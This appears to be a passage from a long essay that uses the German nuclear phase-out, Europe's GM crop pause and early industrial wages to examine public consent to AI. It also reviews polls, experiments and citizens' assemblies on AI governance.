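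Sweden is now going further. Vattenfall (2026), the state-owned power company, announced in June that the state would take 60 percent of a company planning three new reactors. Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026) mentions a possible cost of around €40 billion. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that the four parties forming the next government have agreed to keep the focus on nuclear power.

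The long commitment Weinberg described is now a budget item in Sweden. POWER's *Blykalla, Studsvik File for Up to 1.7 GW of New Swedish Nuclear* reports that the government proposed taking on part of the cost of managing the new reactors' waste. The liability could run from 2035 to 2159, mostly after everyone who voted in the 1980 referendum has died.

A Swedish inquiry has also proposed compensating companies if a political decision shuts their reactors, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026). Like any exit payment, this compensation might lead a government short of money to keep a reactor running to avoid paying.

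### What refusal cost Germany

Germany had 17 reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government, which had extended the reactors' lives months earlier, closed eight of them. Parliament then voted 513 to 79 to close the rest in stages, and the last three shut in April 2023. The state paid the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

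That was the smaller part of the cost. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) compared what happened with what would probably have happened had the reactors stayed open. The economists trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly electricity output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors were still operating.

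Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €35 to €95 per German, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and a much higher cost of $12 billion a year.

*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases to the closures. That would average fewer than 500 deaths a year from 2011 to 2023. Pineda and colleagues call the policy "misguided", so they are hardly neutral, but their estimate is lower than the 2019 one. The death toll is uncertain by at least a factor of two, but both estimates are well above zero.

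According to Jarvis, policymakers could conclude that the closures were worth their cost only if they greatly overestimated the danger or the damage of a nuclear accident. Yet 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that many people lacked information. A reactor accident is frightening and has an obvious cause, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

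Some Germans may have understood the harm from the pollution and still preferred not to live near a reactor. The survey cannot distinguish them from people who never heard about the pollution, and the cost estimate does not count that preference. But the people who died from the pollution could not have known that the policy was killing them, and some of them may have opposed it.

Much of the harm also came from the order in which Germany closed its plants. It could have given up both coal and nuclear power but closed the coal plants first. Information about coal's harms was available long before 2011. In 1979 Weinberg had warned that burning more coal would cause more lung disease and put more carbon dioxide in the air.

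Forecasts about the alternatives were much worse. Kneese wanted to phase out the existing reactors and put the money into other sources, including nuclear fusion. Leading fusion researchers thought a demonstration plant was possible by the mid-1990s, but none exists. Weinberg thought solar power would remain expensive, but it is now one of the cheapest ways to make electricity. Anyone who had permanently settled energy policy in the 1970s, for or against nuclear power, would have relied on one of these mistakes.

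### Europe's pause on modified crops

Scientists create genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's DNA, most often so that it kills insect pests or survives a weedkiller. The European Union (EU) approved several in the 1990s but stopped in October 1998 because too many national governments refused to support new approvals, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999, five of those governments said they would block any more until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. After those rules took effect, the EU resumed approvals in May 2004 with a type of sweet corn for import.

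Governments had little direct evidence that the crops were dangerous, but they had a recent reason to distrust reassurances. British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until 1996, when they had to admit that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Most shoppers also had nothing to gain, because the first GM crops saved farmers work or money, while the food tasted the same and cost about the same. The people whose objections politicians heard most therefore gave up little by refusing it.

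In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, *GM Nation?*, with more than 600 local meetings. Over half of the roughly 37,000 people who returned questionnaires said they never wanted GM crops to be grown. These people had chosen to take part, so they were not typical. The organizers also recruited 77 people who had shown no special interest in the subject. As this group learned more, its members mostly became more doubtful about GM crops, though they also saw more possible benefits for poor countries.

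The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the pause at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals but did not decide whether GM food was safe. The pause had ended by then, but the case shows that other countries can punish a society for delaying a technology.

The EU decides which GM products may enter the market, and since 2015 each member country can ban its farmers from growing GM crops. Most have done so in all or part of their territory. Their farmers still feed animals on imported soybeans, most of them genetically modified. A critic could fairly call this hypocrisy, since Europeans benefit from a crop they won't let their own farmers grow, but it also shows that unbundling the decision to sell GM products from the decision to grow them can work in practice.

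### What the pause cost, and whom

Later evidence mostly favors the crops. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that, on average, adopting GM crops raised yields by 22 percent, raised farmers' profits by 68 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries. Farmers who adopt a new seed early may already be better farmers, which would exaggerate the effect, but a randomized trial of insect-resistant eggplant in Bangladesh avoided that problem and still found yields more than 40 percent higher.

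*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review of hundreds of studies by the U.S. National Academies of Sciences, found no good evidence that eating GM food was riskier than eating other food. It also found no sign that the crops had made national yields in the United States rise faster than before. Some weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkillers used with the crops. So Europe probably gave up moderate gains and avoided some problems on its farms, but it did not avoid any known danger to health.

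The losses may have been more serious in Africa. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid containing GM corn. Its officials doubted that the corn was safe and worried about losing exports to Europe if the seeds spread. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European governments and campaigners had passed their caution on to African countries through aid, trade and advice.

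In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), Justus Wesseler and colleagues tried to measure the harm from such delays. For an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria, they estimated that each year of delay cost $33 million to $46 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The highest figure for deaths is 30 times the lowest, so the estimate is better evidence of the kind of harm than of its size. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019.

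Europe is only partly to blame for this, though the people with the most to gain from better crops had no vote on European Union policy. African governments had their own reasons for caution, and some delays were technical. Early versions of Golden Rice, a GM rice meant to prevent blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency, contained too little of the nutrient. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

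The pause was at least easy to reverse. Ministers could resume approving crops whenever they chose, and they did so within six years. The harvests lost in the meantime could not be recovered, but a gene that had spread into wild plants might also have been impossible to recall. This uncertainty was a reasonable argument for a short delay in 1998, but it became weaker with each year that people elsewhere ate the food without apparent harm.

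### Wages in early industrial Britain

British workers had no comparable chance to refuse. Before 1832 only about one man in ten could vote, and Parliament mostly sided with machine owners. In 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers, and in 1809 it repealed some old laws that restricted machinery in the wool trade. When textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines, Parliament made the offense punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

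The workers knew what the machines would do to their trades, and handloom weavers' earnings did collapse, but they could not have known how much richer their great-grandchildren would be. Wages lagged behind output for decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

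To illustrate the first pair of figures, suppose a worker in 1780 produced goods worth 100 and earned 60. A worker in 1840 would then produce goods worth 146 and earn about 67. The amount left for owners of capital and land would have nearly doubled, from 40 to 79. Someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before wages caught up.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not raise wages automatically. In their account, British workers began to share widely in the gains when industries such as the railways created new kinds of work instead of mainly replacing workers, and when workers gained power through unions, protest and eventually the vote. If they are right, workers in a society without such pressure may wait a very long time for a fair share.

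The dates only partly fit this. Wages started to grow faster around the middle of the century, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, farm workers could not vote until 1884, and Parliament did not fully legalize unions until the 1870s. Acemoglu and Johnson can point to earlier pressure. Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833 and sent inspectors to enforce the limit, and more than three million people signed an 1842 petition for the vote. But Parliament rejected the petition, and a limit on hours does not by itself raise pay.

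Allen attributes the same pause mainly to a shortage of capital. The new machines and cities needed enormous investment, so profits rose first. Once owners had saved and invested enough of those profits, each worker had more equipment and wages rose. On his account, wages could have risen without the vote.

Other historians question how much there is to explain. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's later index, which Allen used, shows slower growth and has more support. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts accepted that real wages rose little but denied that owners had taken the gains from growth. He found that labor's share of national income changed little.

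Both can be true because workers mostly bought things other than what they made. A weaver might make 10 yards of cloth, each worth a loaf of bread, and earn 6 loaves. A machine then doubles the output to 20 yards, but the price of cloth falls to half a loaf a yard. The weaver still earns 6 loaves, which is still 60 percent of what the cloth sells for. Output has doubled, but neither the weaver nor the employer can buy more bread.

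Politics matters even in this version. Bread was expensive partly because a Parliament full of landowners taxed imported grain until 1846. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in *Power and Progress*: political power probably helped workers gain sooner and more safely, but it was not the only thing that raised their wages. The factories were never likely to go away, but later generations could change the hours, the safety rules, the price of food and the right to organize.

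### How far the comparison goes

Three technologies are far too few to establish a rule, and they are famous because people fought over them. A fair sample would include technologies that societies accepted or dropped without much argument. Hindsight also makes the choices look easier than they were. We can count the deaths from the coal Germany burned, but we can't observe the accident that a reactor might have had.

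The larger difficulty with the comparison is that none of these technologies could improve itself or spread the way software does. A reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, which is why 30,000 votes could stop one. Seeds spread more easily, but a farmer has to wait a season to multiply them. Someone with a copy of an AI model can make another within minutes. GM crops changed little in the nearly six years Europe took to agree on rules for them, but an AI that helps design its successor could change faster than a parliament can write a labeling law.

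## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI developed more slowly and under stricter rules, but many also use it. Their use can be cited as evidence that the public has accepted trading collective control for AI's benefits, and the polls as evidence that it has not.

### Slower and safer

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults across the United States whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". The results, released on September 30 in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that 86 percent supported the requirement and 9 percent opposed it. About three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

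A Wall Street Journal poll found that 57 percent favored immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Austin (2026) cites both figures in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* to argue that the vast majority would refuse to accept what Altman calls "some bad things".

The polls show that people want different terms for AI than the current ones, but they don't show how much harm people would tolerate under better terms. A person can want independent safety tests and still accept some scams and hacking carried out with models that pass them.

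The public is even more cautious about superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Only 5 percent wanted developers to build such systems as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent would allow it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban and published the poll alongside its statement, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But pollsters who don't campaign for a ban have found similar majorities in favor of slowing AI development.

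The size of the majority depends on the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) quotes one that began, "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause". It mentioned no experts who disagreed, so respondents might have deferred to those who proposed the pause. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Reuters and Ipsos found less support when they asked more neutrally whether slowing AI down would be a good or a bad thing. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose among four speeds, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the results for each.

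| Proposal | Poll | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (30%) or slow down (47%) until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac, adults, September 2026 | 77% | 19% would keep the pace or speed up |
| Pause AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | Verasight, 1,509 adults, July 30 to August 4, 2025 | 67% | 16% |
| Slow AI development | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, four days to September 20, 2026 | 55% | 13% |

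Even the lowest figure is more than four times the share opposed. But nearly a third of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or did not answer, and some of them might have picked a side if pressed.

Poll answers about the race with China seem to conflict. In the Reuters poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) found that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed supported stricter rules even when the question warned that China might take the lead. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. These answers are compatible if people want both safety and the lead, but put safety first when a pollster makes them choose.

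### Would people turn down the benefits?

The CBS survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026 found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because respondents hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that in July, 56 percent of 2,011 registered voters had a favorable view of AI and 36 percent had an unfavorable one.

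The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about the moral choice more directly. Of the respondents, 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. But only 35.6 percent agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create it, which is close to the argument from the beach rescue.

People may also doubt that the benefits will reach them. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported by Dataconomy, 64 percent doubted that AI's benefits would be widespread, and only 8 percent thought it "very likely" that everyone would benefit. Someone who expects no benefit can reject the trade without caring much about control, and an ordinary poll can't distinguish that doubt from concern about losing control.

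When pollsters do ask about control, people say they care a great deal. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favors regulation, and few people would probably object to an off switch if they didn't have to give anything up for it. A better test would include such a trade-off.

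### Making people choose between packages

Political scientists study public acceptance with conjoint experiments. They show people two packages that differ in several features at once, ask which one they prefer, and repeat this with other combinations. Because the researchers randomize the features, they can work out how much each one affects people's choices.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report such an experiment, which they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. It put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

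People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. Overall, people slightly preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones. The 12-point effect is real but modest next to the 86-to-9 result in the Quinnipiac poll, though the two figures measure different things and shouldn't be subtracted. Still, people in the experiment often chose a proposal that put innovation first, which someone who saw only the American polls might not expect.

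The countries also differed:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Germany | Strongest preference for safety | Governments |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker preference for safety | Companies, slightly |
| South Africa | Somewhat weaker preference for safety | No significant preference |
| India | Modest preference for safety | No significant preference |
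| China | No statistically significant preference | Governments |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth, and that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. If they are right, a Brazilian who prefers company rules may be making a sensible judgment about Brazilian regulators rather than expressing a wish to give up control. The sample came from a commercial survey company, whose panels tend to miss people without good internet access, which is a bigger problem in India than in Germany.

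People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs are more likely to write the rules, and the experiment also found that they cared less than everyone else about putting safety first.

None of the packages contained a cure or a payment, so the experiment measured what kind of regulation people want, not whether they would accept the full bargain. The polls on data centers come a little closer because they involve a local harm and offers to reduce it. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide bans on construction softened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and limit environmental damage. This means many opponents would negotiate. But the companies would only be removing a harm, and people who accept a data center once it stops raising their electricity bills have not agreed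 to give up their say over it.

### Does using AI mean accepting it?

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Economists have a reason to take such a figure more seriously than a poll, because under the principle of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, people's choices show what they want. People can tell a pollster that they distrust AI companies without giving anything up, but paying $20 a month for a chatbot suggests that they value it at that much or more.

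A choice does show what someone prefers, but only among the options they had. A person who opens ChatGPT prefers using it to not using it, in a world where the model exists and everyone else can use it too. They can't choose a world in which the model came out two years later, after more testing. Their use, like any consent, is therefore weak evidence that they accept a larger arrangement nobody had a reasonable chance to refuse.

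Americans seem to judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, while 50 percent said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Those figures add up to 107 percent, so at least 7 percent of respondents must have given both answers, and the real share could be much higher. Another possible explanation for the gap is that people often rate their own lives more highly than the state of the country, even on subjects unrelated to technology.

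### Resignation

Marketers said that Americans knowingly traded their personal data for discounts and free services, a trade that resembles the AI bargain. In 2015 Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested this claim for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* by surveying 1,506 adult internet users by telephone. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowledge. Seventy-one percent disagreed that it was fair for a store to monitor what they did online in return for free Wi-Fi.

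Yet 43 percent said they would let a supermarket collect data on their purchases in exchange for discounts. Turow, Hennessy and Draper attributed this to resignation. They found that 58 percent of respondents wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had "come to accept" that they had little. These people expected to lose their data anyway, so they took the discount.

People who knew more about what marketers do with data were more likely to take the supermarket's offer, so ignorance doesn't explain the result well. A marketer could reply that these people understood the deal and liked it. The phrase "without their knowledge" also makes the first trade sound sneaky, so the 91 percent probably overstates objections to an open trade. But the two statements about control don't have that problem, and a majority agreed with both.

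There are signs of the same attitude toward AI. The Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) found that a majority expected developers to build superhuman AI, although few wanted it soon. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate near his home. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said. "It's going to evolve." If Theusch used a chatbot to plan a route, it would be odd to count that as approval.

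Telling people that AI is inevitable can lead them to use it out of resignation, and developers can then cite that use as proof that people wanted it.

### What people would pay for everyone to leave

Resigned people at least know that they are unhappy with a trade. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, showed that people can also be eager to use a product that they would rather nobody had. In an experiment with over 1,000 American college students, they used real payments to measure two amounts:

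- How much would a student need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs?
- How much would a student pay to have everyone at the university deactivate, themselves included?

| | Payment needed to leave alone | Payment offered for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

The second column shows that TikTok users would on average pay to make the platform disappear from their campus. The first column alone would give the opposite impression, because under the usual reading of revealed preference it means that TikTok gives these same users an average benefit of $59 a month.

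Both can be true because leaving alone is so unpleasant. Compared with the present, when everyone is on TikTok, a student would be $59 worse off leaving alone and $28 better off if everyone left. A student without TikTok is therefore $87 worse off when everyone else has it than when nobody does. Most of TikTok's apparent value was the value of not being left out. Students with no TikTok account would pay even more, $67, for the others to leave.

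The researchers estimate that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. No user could act on that preference alone. A student who deleted the app would lose the $59 in value and get none of the $28 benefit, because everyone else would still be there.

AI could create the same kind of trap wherever people compete. Suppose a professor grades essays on a curve, so marks depend on rank. A student values the course at 10 if nobody uses AI, because everyone learns more, and at 7 if everybody does. If she alone refuses, she comes last and the course is worth 2 to her. When everyone uses AI, she would need compensation worth 5 to stop alone, but would give up as much as 3 for a rule that bound the whole class. She could subscribe to a chatbot and vote for the rule, and both choices would reflect her real preferences. Job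 applicants, law firms and armies can face the same choice.

With many other uses of AI, people lose nothing when others do the same. A patient who asks a model to explain a diagnosis, for example, would have no reason to pay for everyone to stop. A new medicine also does not become less valuable because other people take it. The findings about TikTok therefore apply to only some of AI's benefits, and not to the cures that developers mention most often.

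The study has other limitations. The students were young Americans at universities where nearly everyone used these apps, and most had never lived without them as adults, so they may have idealized a campus with no TikTok. Giving up an app for four weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than going years without a new AI model. The study shows that people can use a product heavily and still want it gone for everyone, but not how often this happens with AI.

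### How firm are these opinions?

Almost all respondents in these surveys and experiments had little at stake when they answered. In a CNBC poll reported by Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. But when asked about a data center within 10 miles of their home, only 29 percent said they would support it.

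The polling evidence for a slowdown has the same weakness, because a healthy respondent gives up nothing by endorsing standards that slow AI down. If Quinnipiac had asked about standards that delayed a cancer treatment by a year, support would surely have been lower than 86 percent, though perhaps still a majority.

Poll results on data centers also vary suspiciously by pollster. Among all voters in the CNBC poll, 63 percent opposed a nearby data center and 13 percent supported one. A July poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI laboratories, found 38 percent in support and 34 percent opposed, according to Axios (2026). The shift in opinion during the year is too small to explain the whole difference. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* records a 12-point rise in local opposition since the spring,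 to 61 percent, while broader views of AI stayed stable.

Limited knowledge is another problem, and using AI may not fix it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, found that use seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, so ignorance does not seem to explain the demand for rules.

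Politicians may care more about how strongly voters feel. Seven in 10 told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favored guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But people answer that question as if AI were the only issue on the ballot. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that when The New York Times and Siena University polled 1,503 likely voters in early September, 61 percent opposed building AI data centers, yet most gave priority to the economy and foreign policy. Few Americans think either major party has an advantage on AI, according to the Associated Press-NORC poll. A voter who wants slower development may therefore have no obvious way to vote for it, and a legislator can ignore that preference at little risk.

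These weaknesses affect the exact percentages much more than the direction of opinion. Polls by broadcasters, universities, a news agency and an advocacy group all found more support for safety rules or slower development than for the current course. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 1,002 registered voters put the public interest ahead of innovation by 80 percent to 19, with majorities in both parties. Only a very large and consistent error could turn results like these into approval of the current course.

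### What a majority can settle

The polls are enough to refute a developer's claim that Americans have already agreed to trade collective control for the benefits of AI. Widespread use of AI doesn't prove that they agreed, because people also use products that they resent or would vote to abolish.

Surveys and experiments are not enough to show that the bargain is wrong. Most Germans supported the nuclear phase-out that led to deaths from coal pollution. A majority could also accept a danger that falls mainly on a minority, or refuse a treatment that only a minority needs. How much this counts against majority opinion depends on why collective control matters. For an instrumentalist like Arneson, a poll is only evidence about what would make people's lives go well. Christiano would give it more weight, but he defends an equal say in decisions made under rules that protect the losers.

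A majority can't settle questions of fact. In the ABC poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, but the risk would be no smaller if only a tenth did. Brazilians and Indians also seem to want somewhat different rules from Americans, so American opinion doesn't represent their views.

Pollsters also choose the options, as Swedish politicians did in the 1980 referendum. A respondent can't propose a fourth option, ask how long a pause would last, or hear from a patient who is waiting for a drug. Some people would change their minds if they could do these things. When 86 percent of the public wants something its government has not done, there is a strong reason to put the question to people who have time to study it and some power over the decision.

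## What happens when citizens deliberate about AI

A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, is the usual way to give people time to study a question before they answer it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies around the world, and several recent ones have dealt with AI.

### From the lottery to the final vote

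One of them met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that its 40 members made 20 proposals for responsible AI. Organizers of such assemblies usually follow these steps:

1. They send invitations to thousands of random addresses. The Swiss organizers started with 7,000 from the national statistics office, according to the EPFL AI Center.
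2. From the people who volunteer, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in features such as age, sex and place of residence.
3. The members hear from experts who disagree with one another, and question them.
4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with moderators, and draft proposals.
5. The whole assembly votes on each proposal and sends those that pass to the authority that will decide.

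The second draw can correct an imbalance in age, but people who will give up several days to discuss AI may still differ from those who won't. Forty people is also a small sample. If the public were evenly split on a question, the share of members on one side would fall between about 35 and 65 percent in 19 draws out of 20. With 1,000 members, the range would narrow to between 47 and 53 percent. If only 1 percent of people held a view, about two in three assemblies of 40 would include nobody who held it.

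A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, aims instead to find out what the public might think if it knew more. Researchers survey a random sample of people, then bring them together to read briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. Afterward, the participants take the same survey again. They don't have to agree or propose anything. The result is the change in their answers. But the organizers still write every question, as in an ordinary poll.

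### What the companies asked

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise with about 1,000 Americans that was closer to a poll than to an assembly, because the participants never talked to one another. They voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a document of principles for training a model, and trained an experimental model on it. Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

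The exercise had little effect on the company's products. Anthropic added one principle from it, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with input from Claude and some outside experts. Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week in 2025, but mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

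In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote a report connected with the program about who should make decisions about AI and under what oversight. Landemore, who advised the program, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". That is slightly harsh, because in August 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond, and changed some of its written rules as a result.

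Meta came closest to real deliberation. In 2022, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for small-group online discussions of harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, discussed questions about AI chatbots, such as how long they should keep users' data. Rose (2026), who has experience of the program at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that other companies have since joined it.

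### What governments asked

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked a civic assembly of residents how its government should use AI, "or if it should at all", as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) puts it. The assembly's 29 members worked for around 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, and made 35 recommendations. County councilmembers say they will consider making them law. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the assembly's size as 40. If 11 members dropped out, the group that voted may have been less representative than the one the organizers drew.

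California opened its online program, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the strongest support: making companies answer for harm, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Participants chose to join, so their views may not match those of Californians as a whole. The European Union chose its panel of about 150 people by lottery, but AI was only one of the panel's many topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the panel's 23 recommendations will "inform" the European Commission's work.

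An open consultation in Canada shows how much the reported findings depend on who writes the summary. The government used several AI models to sort more than 64,000 responses, aiming for a success rate of at least 90 percent. Even if it met that target, it could have put about 6,400 responses in the wrong category. Its summary echoed much of what ministers had already advocated but did not report how many people held each view, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The ministers may have agreed with the public, but readers could not tell from the summary.

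### How much power people received

Researchers have developed a scale, the Democracy Levels Framework, for comparing such exercises. It runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe it. Their own paper adds another dimension, the stage of development at which people have a say. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Before a model is ready, someone has to decide:

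- whether anyone should build an AI system for this purpose at all;
- which data to collect and train it on;
- who labels the data, and how to settle disagreements between labelers;
- what kind of model to use;
- what to train it to do, and how to balance goals such as accuracy, safety and cost.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public has a legitimate interest in all of these decisions. Most people have no opinion about model architecture, for example, but they may care whether anyone can explain the model's answers or how much electricity it uses.

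Most of the exercises on AI fall near the consultation end of the scale, and the companies mostly asked about the last kind of decision:

| Exercise | What people could influence | Who decided afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An experimental model's principles | Anthropic |
| Meta and Stanford, 2022 to 2024 | Rules for virtual reality and chatbots | Meta |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Written rules for its models' behavior | OpenAI |
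| Snohomish County, 2026 | Whether and how the county uses AI | The county council |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State policy on AI | State officials |
| European panel, 2026 | EU policy on democracy, including AI | The European Commission |

The county assembly was given the most meaningful question because it could advise on whether to use AI at all. A council that follows its advice can keep AI out of a public service. But no vote in Snohomish County could affect whether OpenAI trains its next model.

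Even well-established assemblies rarely have the final say. In Brussels, 45 residents and 15 members of the regional parliament regularly work out proposals together, and the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Elected politicians still decide whether to adopt the proposals. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) finds that most supporters of assemblies prefer this arrangement because they want to strengthen representative government rather than replace it.

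A non-binding assembly can have a large effect if politicians commit to a next step. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum, which passed with 66 percent of the vote. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Ireland's constitution required a referendum to change the ban, whereas Macron could break his promise with few legal consequences.

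### Asking whether to build

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who faults developers in his newsletter Obsolete for never asking the public whether to build AI, calls the companies' exercises little more than "market research". Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would vote to develop a technology designed to replace its own labor, and whether a citizens' assembly or referendum would ever allow AI that improves itself. Amodei had not answered when Lovely published the questions.

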